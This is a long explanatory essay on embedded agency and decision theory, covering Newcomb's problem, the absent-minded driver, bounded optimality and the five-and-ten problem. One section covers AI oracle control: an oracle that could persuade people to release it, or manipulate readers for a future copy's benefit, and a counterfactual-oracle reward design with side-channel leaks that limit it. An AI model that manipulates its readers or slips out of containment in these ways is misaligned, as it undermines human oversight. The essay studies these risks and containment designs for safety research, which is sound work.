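Wyeth's later paper, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), removes the mismatch between the agent and its world-models by giving both access to a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about how probable a program's output is, even when the program consults the same device. In borderline cases it may answer at random, which prevents the contradictions that such self-reference would otherwise cause. The agent's own behaviour is now among its hypotheses, so the usual theorems about learning apply to it.

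Wyeth illustrates the benefit with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, planning to behave properly this time, because it plans its actions and doesn't predict them. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out. Its mixture also gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it avoids the division by zero that stops an agent certain of its own choice. Wyeth leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero.

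With a reflective oracle, it also makes less difference whether one mixture covers everything or separate mixtures cover the agent and the environment. Wyeth argues that the two approaches agree up to a constant factor, so they differ only in their starting biases. That constant can matter more for an agent that acts once than for one with a long life, which eventually sees enough evidence to outweigh it. The million-fold penalty for one unexplained action is also a constant. The post includes a further theorem on when an agent that trusts itself acts almost optimally over time, but Wyeth has marked its proof as broken.

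Kusum, with Wyeth as one of two mentors, shows that a model isn't penalised for leaving part of a sequence unexplained. An incomplete model predicts some positions in a sequence and not others. To compare it with the universal predictor, Kusum fills the gaps with the predictor's own forecasts, so the model neither gains nor loses there. At the remaining positions, its total advantage over the predictor can't exceed a bound set by the length of its description. The predictor's forecasts therefore approach the correct ones where the model makes predictions, even if an adversary picks all the other bits. For rules that involve chance, the result holds for predictors with a reflective oracle but remains open for the ordinary universal predictor.

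If the gaps are an agent's actions, the predictor can learn how the environment responds without modelling the agent. The 20-bit penalty applies to a model that treats the action as random, but not to one that doesn't predict it.

The guarantee is weak for any particular forecast, though. For an incomplete model with a bound of 100 bits, it allows an expected total of up to about 3,500 forecasts that are wrong by more than 0.1, and an agent that decides once could be relying on one of them.

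### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach is to design the agent's payoff so that the record can't affect it. In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that only answers questions (it is unrelated to the reflective oracle). Its answers create a risk because people read them and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. If being free brings the highest reward, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer.

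Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. After it answers, a random "erasure" occurs with some small probability. In that case an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle receives zero, shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best strategy is to report the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error.

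Only the cases with an erasure contribute to the expected reward, so the oracle needs the expected value of *F* in those cases. Because nobody reads the answer there, the answer can't influence the result:

$$\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$$

The oracle therefore forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In the shop example, the scoring sets *q* to zero, whereas the noise assumption only supposes that it is zero. People may still read the log and react to it, but those cases aren't scored.

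Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 made 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

The network learned only from erased cases, so its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5 and publishing that forecast would make it true. The counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for finding such a number, but its forecast of 6 is too low by 1.8 when published.

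Armstrong (2019) adds in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the design doesn't need a reward function, because a plain sequence predictor can be counterfactual in the same way.

The design works best when publishing the answer makes little difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of safe answers, and people always read its choice. They recommend asking it questions whose best answer is the same whether or not it replies. The shop example meets a similar requirement as long as *q* is below 0.45, because the competitor lowers the value of order A without changing which order is best.

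Someone also has to find out the correct answer when the oracle's answer is erased. If the question is whether a treatment works, the oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, because the first oracle might then forecast a world shaped by that answer. In a discussion under *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, a reader suggested that the oracle assume all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that the probability of all the answers being erased shrinks as ε<sup>*n*</sup>, where ε is the chance of one erasure and *n* is the number of questions. With a 1% chance and three questions, it is one in a million.

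Readers of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, another post on the design, questioned what the oracle cares about. A nearly identical oracle will probably face a similar question tomorrow. If today's oracle wants that one to succeed too, it has a reason to manipulate the people who read its answer, even though it gets no reward for doing so. The safety argument requires an oracle that cares only about its own current reward. People could still read a dangerous message that such an oracle produced by accident, especially early in training.

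The design also covers only one part of the record, the answer. Even if no one reads the answer, the machine's heat, timing or power use can still reveal something about the computation. Armstrong and O'Rourke set these traces aside by assuming that the oracle affects the world only through its answers.

### Distance and the loss of detail

A more general defence of the noise assumption is that most traces of a decision fade on their own. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Staff at a warehouse across the country need to know that the shop ordered A, but not which transistors switched or how warm the room became, and none of those details are likely to reach them.

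Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* compares the spread of information to the children's game in which a message is whispered down a line. Over a long enough distance, information survives only if every step transmits it perfectly. Suppose the message is either A or B, and each person mishears it 10% of the time. After one retelling the message is right 90% of the time, after ten about 55%, and after twenty about 51%, which is barely better than a guess.

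A weak trace can still carry information about the decision. In Wentworth's example, the air near a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knows the usual difference can correct for it. Only unpredictable changes, such as those from small air currents, destroy information. If order A always takes longer to compute, someone who knows how the printer and the room behave can infer from a slightly warmer room that order A was chosen.

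*Abstractions as Redundant Information* restates the idea using a gear. Every part of the gear carries information about its overall rotation, so that information is highly redundant. Given the rotation, the small vibrations of two distant pieces of metal are statistically independent. In the weak condition, the letter on the slip corresponds to the rotation, and the details of the computation correspond to the vibrations. If the utility depends only on distant things, and only the letter reaches them, the rest of the record is noise. The argument doesn't support the strong condition, because the letter survives.

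*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* sets a stricter requirement, that a summary should be enough to predict the effects of interventions elsewhere in the system. This is close to the test of altering the log by hand, and a summary with only the letter would fail it if a competitor were reading the log.

The defence is weakest for records that people keep on purpose. A digital log can be as accurate after twenty copies as it was at the start, so it is the kind of information that should survive under the telephone argument. The lower the error rate, the more distance the defence needs. If each whisperer were wrong only 1% of the time, the message would still be right about 83% of the time after twenty retellings. A competitor next door may also read the printer's log before any of its information is lost.

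Distance also doesn't solve the problem of the supplier who reads the program's code. Eleven shops hold copies of that code, so it is redundant in the same sense as the gear's rotation. An account of abstraction based on redundancy would therefore keep the code in the summary, although the payoffs of a single slip don't account for it. The same applies to a record that a later agent uses as its memory, and to a slip that contains a program, where one changed character could matter far from the shop.

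## What the world can learn before the agent acts

Halting the process protects only what comes after the decision. Before then, other people may know enough about the process to predict what it will print. Shredding the printer's log stops a competitor who has to read it, but one who guessed the evening before what would be on the slip has already done the damage by the time the process halts. The computation also uses time, memory and power in a room that other people can enter.

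### Two ways to weigh a prediction

Suppose the competitor predicts correctly with probability *q*, whichever slip the process later prints. If the competitor expects order A, they cut prices that night, which costs the shop 4 in either season. If they expect order B, they do nothing. The competitor's prices are already in place when the process starts, so it is unclear whether the process should count the 4 against order A.

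The expected-utility rule leaves this open, and Everitt and colleagues set out the two standard answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the action:

$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of each outcome if something outside the model sets the action:

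$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The notation do(*a*) stands for a hypothetical intervention that fixes the action at *a*, regardless of what would normally lead to it. This removes the factor *P*(*a* | *s*) from the model.

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. EDT uses *P*(*s* | *a*), the probability of the hidden state given that the agent takes the action. CDT uses *P*(*s*), which is the same for every action. By Bayes' rule,

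$$P(s\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(a)}$$

If the action is equally probable in every hidden state, *P*(*a* | *s*) equals *P*(*a*) and the two cancel. The action then gives no evidence about the hidden state, and each action has the same value under both rules.

The competitor's guess breaks this condition because the hidden state now includes the competitor's prices, which are linked to the slip. Let *k* be the probability the process assigns, before considering either slip, to the competitor having cut prices. Under CDT, order A is worth 7 − 4*k* and order B is worth 5.2 − 4*k*, so A is worth 1.8 more for any value of *k*. Under EDT, order A is worth 7 − 4*q* and order B is worth 5.2 − 4(1 − *q*). If the competitor is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), these come to 3.4 and 4.8, so under EDT the process should print B.

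When the competitor read the log after the slip appeared, the two rules agreed, because the price cut was an effect of the slip. If the competitor makes the same cut the evening before, the rules can disagree. They still recommend the same slip if the competitor is right less than 72.5% of the time, because the evidence is then too weak to outweigh the 1.8.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same structure with higher stakes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

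| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 11,000.

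The CDT column uses Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty at the start. Other starting beliefs change both figures but not the gap between them, because taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever the prediction was. For example, an agent that is 90% sure it will take both boxes should think that the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.108. One box is then worth 108,000 and both are worth 109,000.

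If the agent halted and lost its state as soon as it had chosen, no number in the table would change, because the predictor finished its work before the agent began.

With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Everitt and colleagues argue that decisions with this structure are fairly common for this reason. Employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and parents predict what their children intend to do, often much better than chance. Someone predicting a computer program might do better still by reading its code.

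### One box or two

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a conflict between two principles that normally agree. The first is to maximise expected utility, and the second, dominance, is to choose an option that does better in every possible state.

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so get rich, and everyone involved knows this in advance. One-boxers leave with $990,000 on average, and two-boxers with $11,000. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to CDT. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, alludes to it when a character keeps putting his fingers into what look like electrical outlets. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that under EDT, agents should choose an act at least as desirable as any alternative,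 whereas causal theorists have to hold that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act than they could have.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. A friend who could see inside that box would tell the agent to take both, whatever the friend saw. Someone who takes both and gets only $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking only the opaque box. On this view, the averages compare people who faced different boxes, and the predictor favoured those it expected to take one. A causal theorist can agree that it pays to be the sort of agent that takes one box, and still disagree about what to do once the prediction has been made. If the theorist could choose the agent's program before the predictor examined it, the choice would affect the prediction, so CDT would favour a program that takes one box.

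In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue for taking both boxes without relying on dominance. They give counterexamples to the causal version of the dominance principle and conclude that it is false. Their argument instead uses a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

A second example, the toxoplasmosis problem, poses a problem for EDT. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that infects half the population, attracts its hosts to cats and makes them ill. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Under EDT, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1, or −7, and refusing is worth 0.2 × (−10), or −2, so the agent should refuse. But refusing doesn't cure the parasite, so CDT uses the 50% infection rate for both actions. Petting is then worth −4 and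 refusing −5, so the agent should pet the kitten.

Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by whether following it yields the most utility. By that standard they favour taking one box and petting the kitten, so CDT fails the first test, EDT fails the second, and neither can be the final answer. Causal theorists would dispute the standard, at least for Newcomb's problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also concludes that neither rule gets every case right, but he thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and that other examples, due to Arif Ahmed, support EDT.

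Logical decision theories, described in the Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem*, take another approach. They tell an agent to decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. That output affects both the prediction and the act, so the agent should choose "one box". The parasite doesn't run the agent's algorithm, so the same reasoning would presumably allow the agent to pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues noted that nobody had yet managed to state theories of this kind explicitly and formally.

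Horwich (1985) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute between causal and evidential theories. Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 figures from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% towards taking one box, and 31% gave some other answer.

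### What "one decision" leaves open

A theorist who wants to avoid this dispute has to add something to the assumption that the agent decides once. If *i* is the agent's input, a sufficient condition for EDT and CDT to agree is

$$P(s\mid a,i)=P(s\mid i)$$

for every action and every hidden state that affects the payoff. In other words, once the agent has read its input, its choice tells it nothing more about anything that matters and that the choice doesn't cause. A weaker condition is enough if the theorist only needs both rules to pick the same action. The remaining evidence must then be too weak to change the ranking, as with a competitor who is right 60% of the time.

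The agent's input can account for some of the links between its action and the world. If the agent can feel its attraction to the kitten before it decides, that feeling is already evidence of the parasite, and petting the kitten may add little more. The link to a predictor who has the agent's code is harder to remove. The prediction follows the output of the whole computation, so the agent's choice remains evidence about the prediction until the agent has worked out what it will do.

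The theorist must also decide which facts count as settled before the act. Everitt and colleagues show that CDT can choose differently in two models that agree on the probability of every action and every outcome. Suppose a model of Newcomb's problem has no hidden state, only a 0.99 probability that taking one box yields a million. CDT then recommends one box, because nothing in the model represents money that was already there. EDT gives the same answer in both models. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance, though the division matters only if the action is evidence about the hidden state.

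Updateless decision theory (UDT) may disagree with EDT and CDT even when those two agree. It tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best before any observation and then follow it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate UDT with a card game that Alice plays only once. She receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by giving his honest opinion. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

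Suppose the card is low. If Alice shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. Hiding it can't do better, so she should show it according to both EDT and CDT. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. He then says 1, and she loses a dollar. Her expected loss before the deal is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents. If her policy is never to show the card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. According to UDT, she should therefore hide the low card, even though she plays once and already knows what she holds.

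Bob's statement about a hidden card depends on what Alice would have done with a different one, and the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent raises a similar issue. Making all three rules agree therefore requires a further condition, that no one's behaviour depends on what the agent would do with an input it didn't receive. In the one-decision model, both conditions follow from the assumption that the world has no access to the agent's computation, which rules out Bob as well as Newcomb's predictor, and neither follows from the assumption that the agent acts only once.

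### Five dollars or ten

An agent can also run into trouble by predicting itself. In the problem of the $5 and $10 bills, Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The agent program, *A*, returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10, and the world program, *U*, returns the same number. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* returns 5 then *U* returns *x*, and if *A* returns 10 then *U* returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. It returns 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and 10 if its time runs out first.

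With enough time, the agent takes the $5, even though the obvious true sentence has *x* = 5 and *y* = 10. If the agent found a proof of the sentence with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, it would return 5. The first half of that sentence would then be true because the world program returns 5, and the second half because the agent doesn't return 10. Since the agent can prove that a proof would make the sentence true, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists for the agent to find.

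Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought doesn't correct the error, and the agent never finds out what the $10 is worth because it never takes it.

An agent could instead look for the shortest proof of what each action yields and then take the better action. In this example it would take the $10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But in a world that is harder to predict, the true proof gets longer and the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent is likely to find the spurious one first.

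Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, which prevents division by zero, but the resulting forecasts can still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It therefore expects that if it went right, it would be malfunctioning and would cause harm. An agent that goes left for this reason has learned nothing about what is on the right.

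The usual remedy in machine learning is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what the actions do. This requires many similar decisions. An agent that acted at random on its only turn would risk picking the wrong bill, and it would halt before it could use what it learned.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a settled disposition to steal.

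A Cartesian agent can make this error even though it makes a single decision and has a clean output channel. It avoids the error only by treating its output as a free input to the world. It then compares the $10 that the world program pays for one input with the $5 it pays for the other, and takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who describes a decision problem this way has already solved most of it. The theorist stands outside the world, divides it into an agent and everything else, and can substitute different agents. An agent inside the world can't observe that its environment is a function of its action. The one-decision model assumes the agent has this function, so it avoids the five-and-ten problem without explaining how a real agent could solve it.

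Under this assumption, the agent never reasons about its own code, so it can't take account of someone else who does. In Newcomb's problem, it holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, as CDT does, and takes both boxes. If no one is predicting the agent, it loses nothing by ignoring its own code.

### The cost of thinking

Even if nobody tries to predict the process, it runs on a physical machine, whose heat or timing may reveal the slip's contents before the printer starts. The physical world can also affect the process, since a fault or an overheated component may change the computation halfway through. Proposals for a one-shot AI therefore call for isolation while the program runs as well as a shutdown afterwards.

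Time is the simplest of these factors to put back into the theory. In an example from an essay on Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian start from the same problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. AI researchers had often settled for programs that eventually return the right answer, but a chess program of this kind may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find the best move.

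Their alternative, bounded optimality, asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments it might face, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on the machine in those environments. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so a program that takes too long gets a lower value. Some program must be the best chess player that a particular computer can run under tournament rules, although nobody knows which one.

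Russell and Subramanian prove their first results for tasks in which the agent works like a series of one-decision agents. For example, a mail-sorting machine reads an address, sends the letter to a bin and moves on to the next letter. Each episode ends with one action, after which the program's internal state resets. The program can use several decision procedures, each with a running time *t* and a quality *q*, the expected reward if the agent acts on the procedure's recommendation immediately. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If each unit of time reduces the reward by *c*, the best program runs the procedure with the largest *q* − *ct*.

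In the shop example, suppose a quick procedure takes one hour and selects order A, which is worth 7. A slow procedure takes six hours and determines which season is coming, which raises the expected payoff to 9.4. If the order is due in four hours, the process should use the quick procedure. If there is no deadline but each hour reduces the payoff by *c*, the quick procedure is worth 7 − *c* and the slow one 9.4 − 6*c*. The slow one is better only if *c* is less than 0.48.

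An uncertain deadline makes the order of the procedures matter. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running them in that order has an expected value of 0.25, even though the third can never finish in time. Running only the best procedure has an expected value of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), because it finishes before the deadline 30% of the time.

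Choosing a program for an agent that decides once can be trivial. If the designer knows the exact situation, the best program immediately outputs the best answer, because the designer has already worked it out. Deliberation is worth the time it takes only when the designer doesn't know what input the agent will receive. Russell and Subramanian observe that less-than-ideal deliberation is hard to justify unless one designs the program for the many circumstances it may meet.

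Bounded optimality accounts for the time that computation takes, but not for its other physical effects. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. While a program is still computing, it outputs an empty action and the environment keeps changing. Two programs that output empty actions for the same length of time therefore have the same effect on the environment, even if one heats the room or leaves its intermediate results in memory for someone to read.

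### An agent computed by its environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and removes the separate machine in two steps. The first step moves the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can read and rewrite them, but leaves an outside device with unlimited computing power to run the code. This is already enough to rule out an agent that does as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, whatever it does, but always gives every other agent a reward of 1.

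They then let the environment run the code as well. One can picture the agent as a pattern of cells in a simulated grid such as Conway's Game of Life, where the same rules update every cell. The agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides, and the environment can destroy it. The best agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

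The agent's initial program is *π*<sub>1</sub>, which can be at most *l̃* bits long. At each later step, *ρ* gives the probability that the environment turns the agent into *π<sub>t</sub>*, given the agent's earlier programs. The utility function *u* scores the history, and *γ<sub>t</sub>* sets how much that step counts. The formula has no terms for actions or observations. Everything the agent does, including thinking, is part of how the environment changes between steps, so heat, delay and exposed memory matter if they affect the utility.

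An agent that thinks about an action's consequences now changes the world it is thinking about, which threatens a regress. Orseau and Ring avoid this by defining the value of every possible initial program, given the environment's limits, and selecting the program with the highest value. The agent never has to solve the equation, and the selected program may or may not reason about itself.

This generality makes the theory hard to use. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know very little about *ρ*, which represents the universe we live in. They also say that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework offers no way to calculate *ρ*, since it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems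 to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence. Self-reference also returns when someone tries to build an agent that reasons within the framework. In a working paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares show that a naive design can fall into the procrastination paradox in one model based on formal logic.

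Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework defines intelligence from the position of a superintelligent designer, who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. The equation supports their reading, because it maximises only over *π*<sub>1</sub>, the initial program, and the environment determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring themselves locate real choice in whatever process writes the initial program, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. But although the equation accounts for all the physical resources the agent uses to think, its designer remains a one-decision agent who chooses from outside the world and can find the best program without using any resources.

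## When the agent decides again

Suppose the shopkeeper switches the ordering process back on a week after its first order. Its memory is empty, so as far as it can tell, this is the only order it will ever place. Losing its state did no harm when it had only one choice to make. Now it can't distinguish the two occasions, so it will probably make the same choice both times.

### The absent-minded driver

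The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He needs to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

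If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to drive on, he gets 1. No fixed plan takes him home, but he can leave the choice to chance at each junction. If he continues with probability *p*, the plan is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

Tossing a coin at each junction gives 1.25. The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

A one-decision agent never gains by randomising like this. The expected payoff of a random choice is an average of the options' payoffs, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The driver gains because he uses the same *p* twice on one trip, so his expected payoff includes a *p*² term. Following earlier work by Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may meet the same situation twice on one path without knowing it, a condition they call absentmindedness.

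The driver's two choices are correlated even though nobody predicts him. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that the correlation comes only from his poor memory. So even if an agent is sealed off from predictors and spies, its choice is still correlated with the rest of the world when that world includes another of its own choices.

### Whether to revise the plan

The driver now reaches a junction. He knew that he would, so he has learned nothing, and he still wants the same things. It seems he should carry out his plan. But suppose he works out the best course from where he is. Let *α* be the probability that he is at the first junction. If he continues with probability *p* from now on, he expects

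$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p)$$

Under the plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so *α* is 0.6. Keeping *p* at 2/3 is then worth 1.6 and changing it to 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he appears to gain 0.2 by exiting twice as often as he planned. However, a driver who reasons this way will do so at both junctions, and continuing with probability 1/3 at both gives him an average of only 1.

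The conflict is starker if the driver can't flip a coin. His best fixed plan is to continue, so when he finds himself at a junction, he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting is then worth 2 on average, and continuing is worth 1. But if he concludes that he should exit, he would have concluded the same at the first junction, so he must be there now, and exiting is worth 0.

How to set *α* is uncertain. Piccione and Rubinstein use the long-run share of junction visits, but they also find it reasonable to divide the probability of each trip equally among the junctions it passes. This makes *α* 2/3 instead of 0.6, and the driver would revise *p* to 5/12, which still conflicts with the original plan.

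Several economists replied that there is no paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that this makes him inconsistent. In their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there. If he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

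Gilboa (1997) goes further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, arguing that theorists should always model an agent who meets the same situation twice without recognising it as two agents who each act once. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, published alongside these papers, that this changes the problem, because one of the two agents could always exit while the other always continues. If each is equally likely to come first, the expected payoff is 2, which a single forgetful driver can't achieve.

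The answer depends on what the driver takes himself to control:

| What the driver controls at a junction | Probability of continuing that he has no reason to revise | Value seen from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since he carries out the plan | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| This turn only | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| This turn and any later one | 4/9 | 32/27, or about 1.19 |

Treating the other turn as fixed gives the right answer here, but it can also keep an agent on a bad plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent that makes two moves and forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times. Going left both times is worse, but an agent following that plan gains nothing by changing only one move, so it has no reason to switch at either turn.

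Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can commit to a plan in the bar should continue with probability 2/3. They take no firm view on how he should reason at the junction. They think that each assumption about control has some appeal, and that the usual model of a decision problem doesn't determine which one applies.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) selects the plan made in the bar. Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* models the highway as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, each time with a fresh random input. The best procedure returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. UDT gives the right answer without using *α*, but one commenter on the post calls this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

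Another comment reintroduces *α*. If the driver continues with probability *p*, then *α* is 1/(1 + *p*), and substituting this into his expected payoff at a junction gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This is highest when *p* is about 0.53, still not 2/3. The comment attributes the error to double counting, because the average includes the single payoff from a trip through both junctions twice.

Counting both visits is correct when each visit has its own payoff. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that wins $100 if the trip goes past both junctions, which happens a quarter of the time. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every junction makes $5 on average, because he holds two tickets on winning trips. Someone designing an agent that wakes several times therefore has to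 know whether the payoff comes once per waking or once for the whole run.

### A program that can replace itself

Piccione and Rubinstein also turn the driver's problem into one about self-modification. At every junction, the driver runs a program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. He can then type Y to follow the answer, or N to erase the program and install one that always continues with some other probability *p*\*.

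If the program is rational, the driver should presumably type Y whatever *p*\* is. Suppose its answer is 2/3 and he believes he typed Y at any earlier junction. By the formula above, typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2*p*\* − 1.8*p*\*², which is more than 1.6 for any *p*\* between 0 and 2/3, so he would erase a program that gives the best answer and replace it with a worse one.

The recommendation the driver would never want to replace is to exit with probability 5/9, which gave an expected payoff of 1.19 when evaluated from the bar. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a program is good, and Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise another test that the 5/9 program fails. The choice doesn't arise for a program that halts after one decision, because there is no later run in which a replacement could be used.

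### Remembering and learning

The driver's difficulty would disappear if he could drop a glove at the first junction and look for it at the next. He would exit at the second junction every time and get 4, so the glove is worth 8/3 to him. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids, partly to avoid weighing better memory against its cost. Such a trace would be noise if the driver decided only once, but here it has value because his later choice depends on it.

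A driver with partial memory might recognise the first junction when he is there but be unsure where he is when he reaches the second. Board studies cases like this in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, where what the agent can tell apart depends on where it is, and finds that the best plan in the bar may no longer be the best choice on the road. An agent with more information can also do worse than one with less.

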